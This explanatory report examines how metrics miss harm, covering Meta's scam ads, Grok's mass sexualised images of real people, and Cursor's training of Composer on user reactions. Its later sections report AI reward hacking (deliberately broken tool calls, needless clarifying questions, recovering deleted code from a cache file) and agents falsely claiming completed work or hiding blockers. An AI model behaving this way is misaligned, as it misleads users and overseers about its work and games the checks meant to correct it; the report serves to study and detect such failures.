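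On December 3, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists advertiser verification among the remedies Meta could adopt. In Markovic's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026), Stone replies, "We flat out reject this," and says Meta removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025 and caught 92% of them before any user complained. The removal count doesn't measure how many scam ads remained.

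The fine could reach 6% of worldwide revenue, or about $12 billion on the 2025 figure. But the Commission opened its case in April 2024, and Meta has had 32 months of income from the ads since then. Suppose a quarter of the $7 billion a year came from the EU, a share invented for illustration. Meta would have earned about $4.7 billion there since the case began. Removing the ads in April 2024 to avoid a maximum fine would have made financial sense only if Meta had thought that fine at least 39% likely. A smaller or later fine would have had to be more likely than that.

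### Why customers may not leave

If customers left whenever a product harmed them, r would be large and the law would matter less. Economists have studied several reasons why harmed customers stay.

Buyers may not see the defect, and Gabaix and Laibson show in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006) that competition does not always expose it. For example, a hypothetical hotel's rooms cost it $100 a night. It charges $80, and half its guests unexpectedly spend another $40 on profitable extras such as parking. A rival could charge the full $100 and advertise the first hotel's trick. But guests who understand the trick do best by booking the $80 room and avoiding the extras, so the rival pays for the advertisement and gains no customers. If enough buyers overlook the extras, all the hotels may keep quiet about them.

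Scam ads differ from overpriced parking because the victims pay a third party rather than Meta. The incentive is similar, though, because a competitor that taught people to recognise scams would make Facebook safer for them to use.

People may also use a product more than they want to. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Those who received a tool for limiting their own future use spent 16% less time on social media and similar apps. Using an economic model of the results, the researchers attributed 31% of social media use to self-control problems. A company that solved this problem for its users would therefore lose much of the time they spend on its product.

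Others stay because their friends do. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked college students how much they would have to be paid to give up an app for four weeks while other students kept it. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, which suggests that students valued both apps. But the students would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone at their university, themselves included, give up TikTok, and $10 for Instagram. A student can want an app to disappear and still log in every day because leaving alone is worse, and would then appear loyal in retention data.

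### What pushes companies to fix defects anyway

Meta's reputation seems to have had little effect on how much people use its apps. Users distrusted the company but kept logging in, according to an internal memo mentioned in *Low-quality content never dented Meta's ad numbers, Horwitz tells BBC* (Rijo, 2026). Meta's ad revenue was still growing by 26% a year in the third quarter of 2026, almost a year after the Reuters investigation. It might have grown faster without the scandal, but there was no visible exodus of users or advertisers.

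Business customers have more influence than ordinary users because they spend more and are better placed to notice what harms them. In 2022 Meta told staff to concentrate on scams that impersonated celebrities and major brands, since these could upset advertisers and public figures and so reduce engagement and revenue. Scams that hurt only ordinary users received less attention. An advertiser boycott had likewise put pressure on YouTube before it limited borderline videos.

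Competition from Google put pressure on Meta mostly through regulators. Google said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers, and a Meta review that April concluded that scams were easier to advertise on Meta's platforms than on Google. Meta's staff worried less about users switching than about Google's policy "recalibrating industry and regulatory expectations". Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026) reports that Meta now aims to verify 90% of advertisers, and quotes its policy director for Türkiye and Azerbaijan as saying that it has verified half.

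Removing scam ads could in principle be profitable in the long run if it kept more people using Facebook. Facebook's experiments with fewer notifications and with quality filters showed that such improvements can increase use after a year or two. The benefit of removing scams would be harder to detect, because most users never lose money to one and those who do may blame the scammer rather than Facebook.

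### Grok's sexualised images

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress real people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine. They estimated that at least 1.8 million showed women in a sexualised way. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition and a slightly longer period, and arrived at about three million sexualised images, some 23,000 of them of children.

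xAI had been trying hard to increase use. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, cite two people who said that in meeting after meeting Musk promoted a metric called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to Grok. OpenAI also had a growth target, but xAI wrote the aim into its products more openly. It instructed Ani, a flirtatious companion chatbot, to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's "undivided adoration". It instructed other companions to leave users "wanting more right now".

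Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. An employee who worked on the image generator estimated that since spring 2025 Grok had complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone. Much of this account depends on anonymous sources, and xAI and Musk did not respond to the journalists' questions. The evidence that xAI pursued usage and loosened its rules on sexual content is fairly strong, but it does not establish that Musk wanted to raise the metric by having people undress strangers.

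The metrics nevertheless rose. Grok's average daily downloads between January 1 and 19 were 72% higher than in the same part of December, and the app moved into the top ten free apps on Apple's store. On January 6, X's head of product said that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in the network's history, but did not mention the images. Some of the increase may have come from news coverage and Grok's other features rather than the images.

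On this evidence, bad publicity did not reduce use in the short run and may have increased it. ChatGPT and Gemini had stricter rules on images of real people, yet Grok gained on them in the rankings. The people in the photographs were often not Grok users, so their anger would barely affect r unless they left X. Businesses that buy AI for their own staff might have been more cautious, but they were not the customers asking for these images. Nineteen days of download data is far too little to judge whether the new users stayed.

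Governments reacted faster than customers did. Britain, India, Malaysia and others began investigations in January, and California's attorney general and the European Commission opened their own. On January 8, X restricted image generation on the network to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images, though critics said X was now charging for the abuse. The following week, X stopped Grok's public account from producing images of real people in revealing clothes, and xAI promised to block such images in the Grok app wherever they were illegal. Siddiqui and colleagues found that people in the United States could still make them in the app after the announcement.

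## Cursor's training on its users' reactions

Cursor makes a code editor in which AI agents write and change software. It trains its own coding model, Composer, partly on how users react to the model's work. OpenAI also used user reactions when it added thumbs-up clicks to the training of GPT-4o, but Cursor can repeat the cycle of release, feedback and training every five hours. If a fault gets good reactions, each round of training can make it more common.

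Cursor described the method in March 2026. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) also reports two cases of reward hacking, in which Composer learned to protect its reward without doing better work. By July, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had bought Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### The five-hour loop

Developers mostly train coding models on simulated tasks, and Cursor does too. But it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it, so Cursor supplements this training with real sessions. Each cycle has five steps:

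1. The editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer, in sessions that add up to billions of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).
2. Cursor converts those responses into rewards.
3. Cursor trains the model on those rewards.
4. Cursor runs the new version through fixed tests, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' work.
5. If the tests show no significant decline, the new version goes to users.

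Cursor moves this quickly so that the feedback comes from the same version it is training, or nearly the same one. Training on older data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. But five hours leaves no time for a week-long A/B test like the ones Meta ran on its chat characters, so the fixed tests have to catch most of the problems in a new version.

### What the two measures assume

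Cursor ran an A/B test on Composer 1.5. Edits that persisted in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. Cursor gives no margins of error or starting levels, and it doesn't say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points.

Heule and Katz explain in *Continually improving our agent harness* how Cursor measures quality in its A/B tests. The "Keep Rate" is the fraction of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. Cursor also uses a language model to check the user's replies for signs of satisfaction. Moving on to the next feature can count as a sign of success, and pasting an error message as a sign of failure.

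Unlike thumbs-up clicks, these measures cover people who never rate anything. Cursor staff had discussed this weakness of ratings, according to ZenML's *Reinforcement learning for code generation and agent based development tools*. Each measure also records some reactions that the other misses. A developer who silently rewrites bad code lowers the Keep Rate, and one who complains but leaves the code in place adds a dissatisfied follow-up.

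The Keep Rate relies on people removing bad code and keeping good code, but code can survive for other reasons. *Will It Survive?* (2026) tracked agents' code in 215 open-source projects and found that a file's size and recent changes were better predictors of whether anyone would modify the code than the code itself was. In an A/B test, differences between files should average out across the two arms. In a reward for individual edits, they add noise, and a model could in principle learn to put its code in files that people seldom touch.

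A 2.28% gain may also be less certain than a large number of edits makes it look, because edits by one Cursor user probably tend to be kept or removed together. Similar grouping affected the results in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), which used the same projects to compare human code with code from Devin, an agent that works largely unsupervised. Of its 22 comparisons across projects, 15 indicated that people modified Devin's code sooner if every line counted as independent evidence, but only three did once the analysis allowed for lines in the same project changing together.

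The satisfaction measure counts a user who moves on as having got what they wanted. Like chatbot ratings, both measures miss faults that the user hasn't noticed.

### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which are structured instructions that Cursor's software carries out. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to write invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for those examples.

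A simple calculation shows why training favoured broken calls. Suppose the reward is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and that Composer succeeds at a task with probability p. The average reward for an honest attempt is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. An example with a broken call is discarded, which leaves Composer unchanged, just as a reward of zero would. Breaking the call is therefore better whenever p is below one half. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt averages −0.6, compared with effectively zero for a broken call.

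Training makes the broken call more likely without having to reward it directly, because it makes failed attempts less likely and the probabilities of everything the model might do must add up to 100%.

Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the simple model, a broken call then gets a reward of −1, so an honest attempt is better if it has any chance of success.

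Jackson and colleagues don't say what revealed this hack. The reward could not have revealed it, because Cursor threw away the relevant examples, presumably along with any complaints from those users. The rate of tool errors more likely did. Heule and Katz describe alerts that fire when a tool's errors rise well above the usual level for a given model. Such an alert would catch a sudden jump, but it could miss a slow rise if Cursor kept updating the usual level from recent versions.

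The same incentive can arise whenever training leaves out a type of failure. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites another team's finding that excluding overlong answers from training made a model's answers grow too quickly. Cursor tried excluding overlong answers on a small scale, saw no benefit and kept them in training.

### Clarifying questions

The second hack was less obvious because it involved asking clarifying questions, which is often desirable. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask a question when an edit was risky. Cursor wants the model to ask about ambiguous requests and has a separate test for over-eager editing. But a quirk in the reward meant that asking more questions never became a disadvantage.

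In a hypothetical set of 100 requests, 60 are easy, and users keep 95% of the resulting edits. The other 40 are risky, and users keep 40% of those edits.

| | Composer edits every time | Composer asks about risky requests |
|---|---|---|
| Edits made | 100 | 60 |
| Edits kept | 73 | 57 |
| Share of edits kept | 73% | 95% |

Users end up with 16 fewer useful edits, yet the Keep Rate rises by 22 points. Dissatisfied follow-ups could fall as well, because Composer makes fewer bad edits and a user who answers its question isn't complaining. Both of Cursor's main measures could improve while the model did less work. In practice some users would answer the question and then get a good edit, so the loss of useful edits would be smaller.

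Cursor caught this hack by monitoring the share of responses in which Composer edited code. That share would have fallen steeply without intervention. It helps to track such a number over many versions. If the editing rate fell by 0.5% with each version, people would probably miss a single drop, but after the 34 or so versions that Cursor can release in a week, the rate would be about 16% lower.

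Cursor then changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, but it hasn't published the new formula. One possible fix is a small penalty for each question. If a kept edit scores 1 and a removed edit −1, a risky edit in the example scores −0.2 on average, which is worse than the 0 for asking a question. With a penalty of 0.3 per question, the edit scores higher. Asking would still score higher when a request is so vague that users would keep only 20% of the edits, since those edits would average −0.6.

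A falling editing rate can be an improvement if the model was over-eager, so someone at Cursor had to look at the decline and decide that the model was avoiding work.

### Does each hack become a bug report?

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on live users makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also makes it harder for a model to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users need working code and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

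Their argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, in which case a higher reward means a better model by definition. But reward hacking is possible only where the reward fails to do so, so this reasoning doesn't help find hacks. Cursor's reward left out a whole class of failures in the first case and didn't count needless questions against the model in the second.

Users can still expose a hack that annoys them if their annoyance affects the reward or a metric that staff watch. Otherwise, some other metric that someone is tracking has to change. In the second case, that metric was the editing rate, and Cursor credits its monitoring rather than user complaints with finding the hack.

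Cursor has also caught reward hacking without live users, which weakens the contrast between live use and simulation. In one type of simulated task, Cursor removed a feature from a program, asked the model to rebuild it, and scored the result with the program's tests. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once recovered part of a deleted function from a leftover cache file. Another time it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a software interface. Cursor found these shortcuts with AI monitoring tools. Such monitoring can catch a hack even if users are happy and every metric looks normal, provided the monitor recognises the behaviour as a problem.

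### Code that persists because nobody has found its flaw

Suppose a developer asks for a feature that restarts a server. Composer writes code that works, and the developer moves on to the next task. But the code passes text to the operating system in a way that lets an attacker insert commands. The edit persists and the user seems satisfied, so Composer earns a good reward for both. The editing rate doesn't change.

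Flaws like this occur in real projects. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a change by GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant, that opened the program hysteria2 to this kind of attack if the command included user input. A later change removed the risk. In Intel's librealsense, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant, which caused an error when the program ran. A maintainer fixed it more than three weeks later.

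Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If it had made the librealsense mistake and the user hadn't noticed within that hour, Cursor could have released about 100 more versions of Composer before anyone corrected the code.

Liu and colleagues ran automatic code checkers on 302,600 commits (saved changes) by AI assistants, including Cursor, and found 484,366 issues. Of those they tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. This figure doesn't measure how often dangerous flaws survive, because most of the issues were "code smells", which make a program harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it wrong, and developers had had little time to fix the newest ones. But the study shows that software can find many lasting faults without user complaints. Cursor could therefore use the number of new security warnings as a guardrail metric, though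 it would miss flaws that the checkers don't detect.

Training might even favour the flawed code. If a developer deletes a safety check because it looks unnecessary, the Keep Rate falls, whereas code written without the check may be kept in full. Cursor hasn't reported this happening, but neither of its two main measures would discourage it.

The problem gets worse as people read less of the code. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that, in Cursor's data, the share of developers who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10% to about 40% in a month, though some of them may review the code later. In a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, 96% of developers said they didn't fully trust AI code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing.

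If review catches half the flaws in the code it covers and nothing else catches any, a rise in unreviewed code from 10% to 40% increases the share of flawed edits that survive from 55% to 70%. The Keep Rate would rise even though the code was no better. An A/B test would still compare two versions fairly, but it would be less sensitive to differences in hidden flaws.

### Rarer feedback from longer tasks

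Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer, with users returning every few hours or less often. They argue that feedback would then be rarer but "crisper", because the user would judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. This is plausible for faults that appear only when the whole program runs. For example, a developer can't tell from one edit whether a payment system works, but can test the finished system.

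Even a clearer signal of success or failure may be a poor guide to what the model should change. In its account of Composer 2.5, Cursor calls the final reward for a long task a "noisy signal" of where something went wrong. For example, one call to a nonexistent tool among hundreds of valid calls hardly affects the outcome. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to act as it would have with the hint. But Cursor must identify the mistake before writing the hint.

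Cursor would also have fewer user reactions to learn from. If users react every four hours instead of every hour, Cursor gets a quarter as many reactions in the same time, which doubles the standard error of an average.

Each verdict would also cover more code. Cursor reports that the median size of a pull request, a set of changes a developer submits for approval, more than doubled during 2026. Approving a pull request clearly signals acceptance, but it doesn't mean anyone read every line.

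Cursor's latest models are versions of Grok that it trains jointly with SpaceXAI. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, that model learned from trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' interactions with agents. For Grok 4.7, Cursor weighted reinforcement learning towards problems that take many hours. A user who comes back after that long may rely on the agent's report of what it did, and such reports are sometimes false.

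## Agents whose unfinished work is logged as done

When an agent works alone for hours, its developer needs a way to record whether it finished the job. Checking the work itself is slow, so the log is often based on the agent's closing message, a passing test, an automated judge's verdict or the absence of a complaint, any of which can occur when the job is unfinished.

### How a success gets into the log

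The agent's own report is the easiest evidence of completion to collect. In AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated email, payment and music accounts, the agent ends a task by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) found that two of the four agent designs in the published results wrote "success" every time they ended a task, whether or not they had completed it, so their entries show only that they stopped.

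A passing test is better evidence, but only of what the test covers. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. After the test passed in 19 milliseconds, the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung when the user tried it immediately afterwards.

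An automated judge is a language model that reads the record of a session and decides whether the agent succeeded. It can cover far more sessions than people can, but the record includes the agent's confident account of its own work, which may mislead the judge. A developer can also treat a lack of complaints as success. Cursor, for example, counts a user who moves on to the next feature as satisfied.

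### File reviews that skipped files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built a benchmark called OverclaimBench to measure overclaiming, in which an agent's final report claims work that its own record shows it did not do. They set agents five jobs:

- auditing the security of a billing service;
- reviewing a cloud configuration;
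- deciding whether a payments service was ready to ship;
- vetting a collection of mathematical proofs;
- turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief.

Each job required the agent to go through a folder of files and report the scope of its review. An honest and complete review was always possible, because the files fitted within every model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) and the researchers did not break any tools or put the agents under pressure.

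Each of the twelve models did every job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. This left 1,140 runs. Eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own coding tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Smyth and colleagues gave an agent credit for a file if anything it opened or searched contained even one line unique to that file. They also planted one to four defects in each folder and checked whether the agent reported them.

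| What the agent did | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and said so | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they misled the user by claiming a full review or by not mentioning the skipped files.

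These figures show what would happen to a log that relied on the agents' reports. Let c be the share of jobs that agents complete, and m the share of incomplete jobs in which the agent doesn't disclose the gap. A log that counts a job as done unless the agent discloses a gap records a completion rate of

c + (1 − c) × m.

If an agent finishes 32.1% of its jobs (c = 0.321) and reports 80.4% of the unfinished ones as done (m = 0.804), the log shows 87% of jobs complete. A new version that did the same work but reported every unfinished job accurately would reduce m to zero and the logged completion rate to 32%. In an A/B test, this honest version would look much worse, and a launch rule based on logged completions would reject it.

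Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file. This comparison pools all five jobs, so part of the difference may arise because agents skipped more files in jobs with harder-to-find defects. But reading clearly mattered, since agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects than those that claimed a full review, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

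In another 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents (additional agents working under the first) or forbade it. Delegation helped agents cover more files, but when delegating agents left a review incomplete, they failed to disclose the gap in 83 to 100% of runs, depending on the model.

The 67.9% figure applies only to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues used large, nested folders partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may make that model or its developer look worse than it should.

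### False claims in real coding sessions

Yang and colleagues looked for the same problem in ordinary work. They randomly sampled 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents in public software projects, and compared each report with the record of what the agent had done before writing it. In 162 reports (37.24%), the record contradicted or did not support at least one claim. Fifty-seven reports contained three or more such claims.

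Some of these claims were harmless, such as a miscount that left the rest of the agent's comparison usable. Others could have led someone to rely on work that didn't exist. Yang and colleagues also analysed 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. The rest mostly involved misread results, results credited to the wrong file or version, and mistaken technical explanations.

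In one case, a user wanted an agent to update a contributor's pull request. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a shared repository and reported "Done". A log of test results, pushes and closing messages would have shown three signs of success. The tests and the push had succeeded, but the agent's report was wrong because the update was unfinished.

But the pull request came from the contributor's own copy of the project, known as a fork, and the agent had pushed to a new branch of the main repository instead. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. When the user challenged it, the agent inspected the pull request and tried another branch name, which changed nothing. It eventually found that it had been using the wrong repository, connected to the fork and pushed the merged changes there. A final check showed that the pull request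 now included them and had no conflicts.

Sorting out an admitted false claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, excluding the time the user spent reading and replying. A few long cases raised these averages, and the medians were three turns and 5.6 minutes.

Users who caught a false claim were also less happy. Yang and colleagues labelled 40.28% of the messages in these cases as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions. Without the messages in which users first objected, the figure was still 30.71%. The false report may not have caused all of the dissatisfaction, since people also get annoyed when their software doesn't work.

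A developer who tracks dissatisfaction could detect only the false reports that users had already caught. Someone who believes a false "done" has no reason to complain about it. Yang and colleagues found their cases through users' challenges, so they couldn't follow the claims that no one caught. They also didn't screen the comparison sessions for false reports. If more than a third of work reports contain an unfaithful claim, many of those sessions probably did too. The lower dissatisfaction rate in those sessions would then be based partly on users who had been misled without knowing it.

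User dissatisfaction is an unreliable way to compare agents over time because it depends on how many false claims users catch. Suppose 37% of sessions contain a false claim. Users are dissatisfied in 40% of messages when they catch the claim and in 18% otherwise. If they catch half of the claims, they are dissatisfied in about 22% of all messages. If they become busier and catch only a tenth, the figure drops to about 19%, even though the agent makes false claims just as often.

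### Customers who leave without an answer

A customer service vendor can earn money when a customer stops replying. Intercom sells an AI agent called Fin that answers questions from other companies' customers, and it charges those companies $0.99 for each conversation Fin resolves. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom's guide to its billing, a customer can confirm a resolution by writing something like "that helped". If the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help, Intercom counts an "assumed resolution" and charges the same price. This includes frustrated customers who leave, according to the guide.

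Intercom does limit the practice. It doesn't charge if Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person, or if the customer disappears after Fin asks a clarifying question. It also cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help, but this doesn't cover someone who gives up and phones the company. Intercom still counts a conversation as resolved, and charges for it, when a customer asks for a person but stops replying before providing information that the company has set Fin to collect first.

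In a hypothetical set of 1,000 conversations, Fin answers 500 properly and hands 250 to staff, and in the other 250 the customer gives up after a useless answer. Fin's resolution rate is 75%, and Intercom earns $742.50, a third of it from customers who gave up. If an update made Fin hand 100 of those customers to staff, they would get better service, but the resolution rate would fall to 65% and Intercom would earn $99 less.

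The company that pays the bill has a reason to check it, unlike many users of a free chatbot, and Intercom lets it look up every conversation it paid for. Some buyers have objected. In a thread on Intercom's forum titled *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, one suggested excluding conversations that a human agent mostly resolves after they time out.

### Automated judges and confident endings

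A judge that reads every session could in principle catch the failures that users miss. Advani tested this on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A check of the system's final state, such as the airline's database, shows whether the agent did what the customer needed. Of 1,730 failed runs, 616 were false successes, in which the agent told the customer it had done something it hadn't, such as processing a refund.

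False successes made up 45% of failures at the airline and 47% at the shop, but only 3% at the telecoms company, where the simulated customer could check the system's state independently. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can verify them, but one such setting is not enough to rule out other explanations.

Advani tested whether five language models, using five different sets of instructions, could tell false successes from real ones. When comparing a randomly chosen false success with a randomly chosen real one, the best judge identified the false one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Giving the judges a full specification of the task, which the agents didn't have, did not improve the result.

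The agents' wording swayed the judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs in which the agent confidently claimed completion 0.27 to 0.36 points closer to complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of what the agent had actually done. When the judges compared a failed run in which the agent falsely claimed success with one in which the agent admitted failure, they usually considered the honest run the worse failure. A developer who used such a judge to score an agent in training would reward the agent for hiding its failures.

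When Advani removed the closing message, the best judge improved only from 58% to 64%, so confident language can't fully explain the judges' errors. The judges also did badly on AppWorld, where they saw only a list of the agent's actions and no closing message. There they tended to mistake a long series of actions for a finished task, even if the agent had only looked things up and changed nothing.

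Advani got better results from a much simpler program, a classifier trained on the words and phrases in tau2-bench runs. If staff reviewed the 10% of runs it rated most suspicious, they would see 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. However, half of its alarms would be false, and it lost much of its accuracy when Advani trained it on the airline tasks and tested it on the shop tasks, or the reverse. In a small test, rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdicts of both classifiers and judges in roughly 20 to 25% of cases.

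### Correct results reached the wrong way

Checking the database exposes false successes but misses corrupt successes, in which the agent reaches the right end state by breaking rules it was meant to follow. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for corrupt successes on an earlier version of the same benchmark. They gave three models the airline's and shop's written policies, then had GPT-5 examine every run the benchmark had scored as a success. GPT-5 checked whether the agent had followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, done what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered all their questions.

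The share of successes that failed at least one check ranged from 27% for GPT-5 to 78% for Mistral-Large-3. Cao and colleagues examined all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks by hand. Actions that broke the policy made up about a quarter to a third of the violations, depending on the model. Many of the rest were false statements, such as an invented flight detail or a policy that doesn't exist. The hand check confirmed about 94% of the cases, but it couldn't measure how many violations the judge had missed.

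The distinction could change which model a company buys. On the shop's tasks, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded 68% of the time and Kimi-K2-Thinking 61%. Kimi led by 27% to 16% when only successes that passed every check were counted. The ordinary success rate leaves out both trivial misstatements and unauthorised refunds. The stricter count includes them but gives them equal weight, so it doesn't show which model would do more damage.

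OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and classify it as reward hacking. Training could produce this habit if it rewarded browser use without checking whether it helped.

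The user may still get the right sum, and a log of tool calls would record that the model consulted the web. The harm is probably small in most cases, but the answer appears better researched than it is. Later models did this too, in 11 of every 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 35 of every 100,000 for GPT-5.4.

### Detectors, scores and new instructions

Newer models make better judges than those Advani tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a work report and the record behind it, and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It caught 60% of them. They then built FaithDetector, which has the same model extract each claim, look for evidence in the record and check for the kinds of error they had found in real sessions. FaithDetector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. It could warn users before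 they accept the work, but it needs a detailed record of the agent's actions, and Yang and colleagues tested it only on public projects.

Developers have also begun to measure their models' false reports. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's reports on its Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviour it found in coding sessions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on deception in coding and on how the model behaves when its search tool is broken.

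Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that OpenAI's graders caught GPT-5.4 misrepresenting completed work in 259 of every 100,000 replies in real ChatGPT conversations, or about 0.3%, almost the same rate as GPT-5.2. Yang and colleagues found a much higher rate, 37%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's covers all kinds of replies, most of which presumably don't report on any work, and excludes the company's coding agent, Codex.

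The same researchers tried to predict these rates by having a new model write the next reply in real conversations with an older one. They did this for GPT-5.4 without looking at data on its real use. They predicted that lying about tools would rise from 65 to 198 per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 207. They greatly underestimated calculator hacking, predicting 1.7 when the actual rate was 35. A developer could use such forecasts to hold back a model that users would have rated highly, but would still have to decide which kinds of false claim to count.

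OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit any mention of an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". As a quick fix, OpenAI added instructions to Codex in November 2026 that substantially reduce the omissions. The instructions don't remove the underlying tendency, though, and a business that runs the same models in its own software may have to write its own instructions.

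Training could address the cause, but it has had limited success so far. Smyth and colleagues write that OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting that it had failed. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. Those reviews were tedious rather than impossible, so the models may have learned to admit when a task can't be done but not when they have left one unfinished.

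Using a detector such as FaithDetector as a reward signal would be more direct, but Yang and colleagues warn that agents may learn to evade it. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model trained to simulate software environments learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised its scores from a judge without making it more accurate. An agent could also avoid false claims by claiming almost nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest testing any such scorer on three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate, and one so cautious that it omits things the agent did.

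## Whether these failures get harder to catch as AI grows more capable

A more capable AI could make failures that metrics count as success harder to catch, because it can find more ways to raise a metric without doing what the metric was meant to measure, and its mistakes may be harder for people to spot. But it also does more of its work properly, so there are fewer failures to catch, and developers can use it to check other models.

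A more capable AI can fail less often while a larger share of its failures goes unnoticed. In a hypothetical example, an agent fails 40 of 100 tasks, and users notice 20 of those failures. Its successor fails only 20 of 100, but users notice just 2. The developer's records show a tenfold drop in failures, while the number users miss falls only from 20 to 18.

### Optimizing an incomplete proxy

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, and who gives a machine a goal that includes only some of them. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a machine that pursues any fixed incomplete goal for long enough will leave the person worse off than at the start, with no limit to the loss.

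One of their examples is a recommendation system whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement quality are easier to measure than well-being, so the designer uses their sum as the proxy. The starting values in this table are invented.

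| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Some optimization | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| More optimization | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
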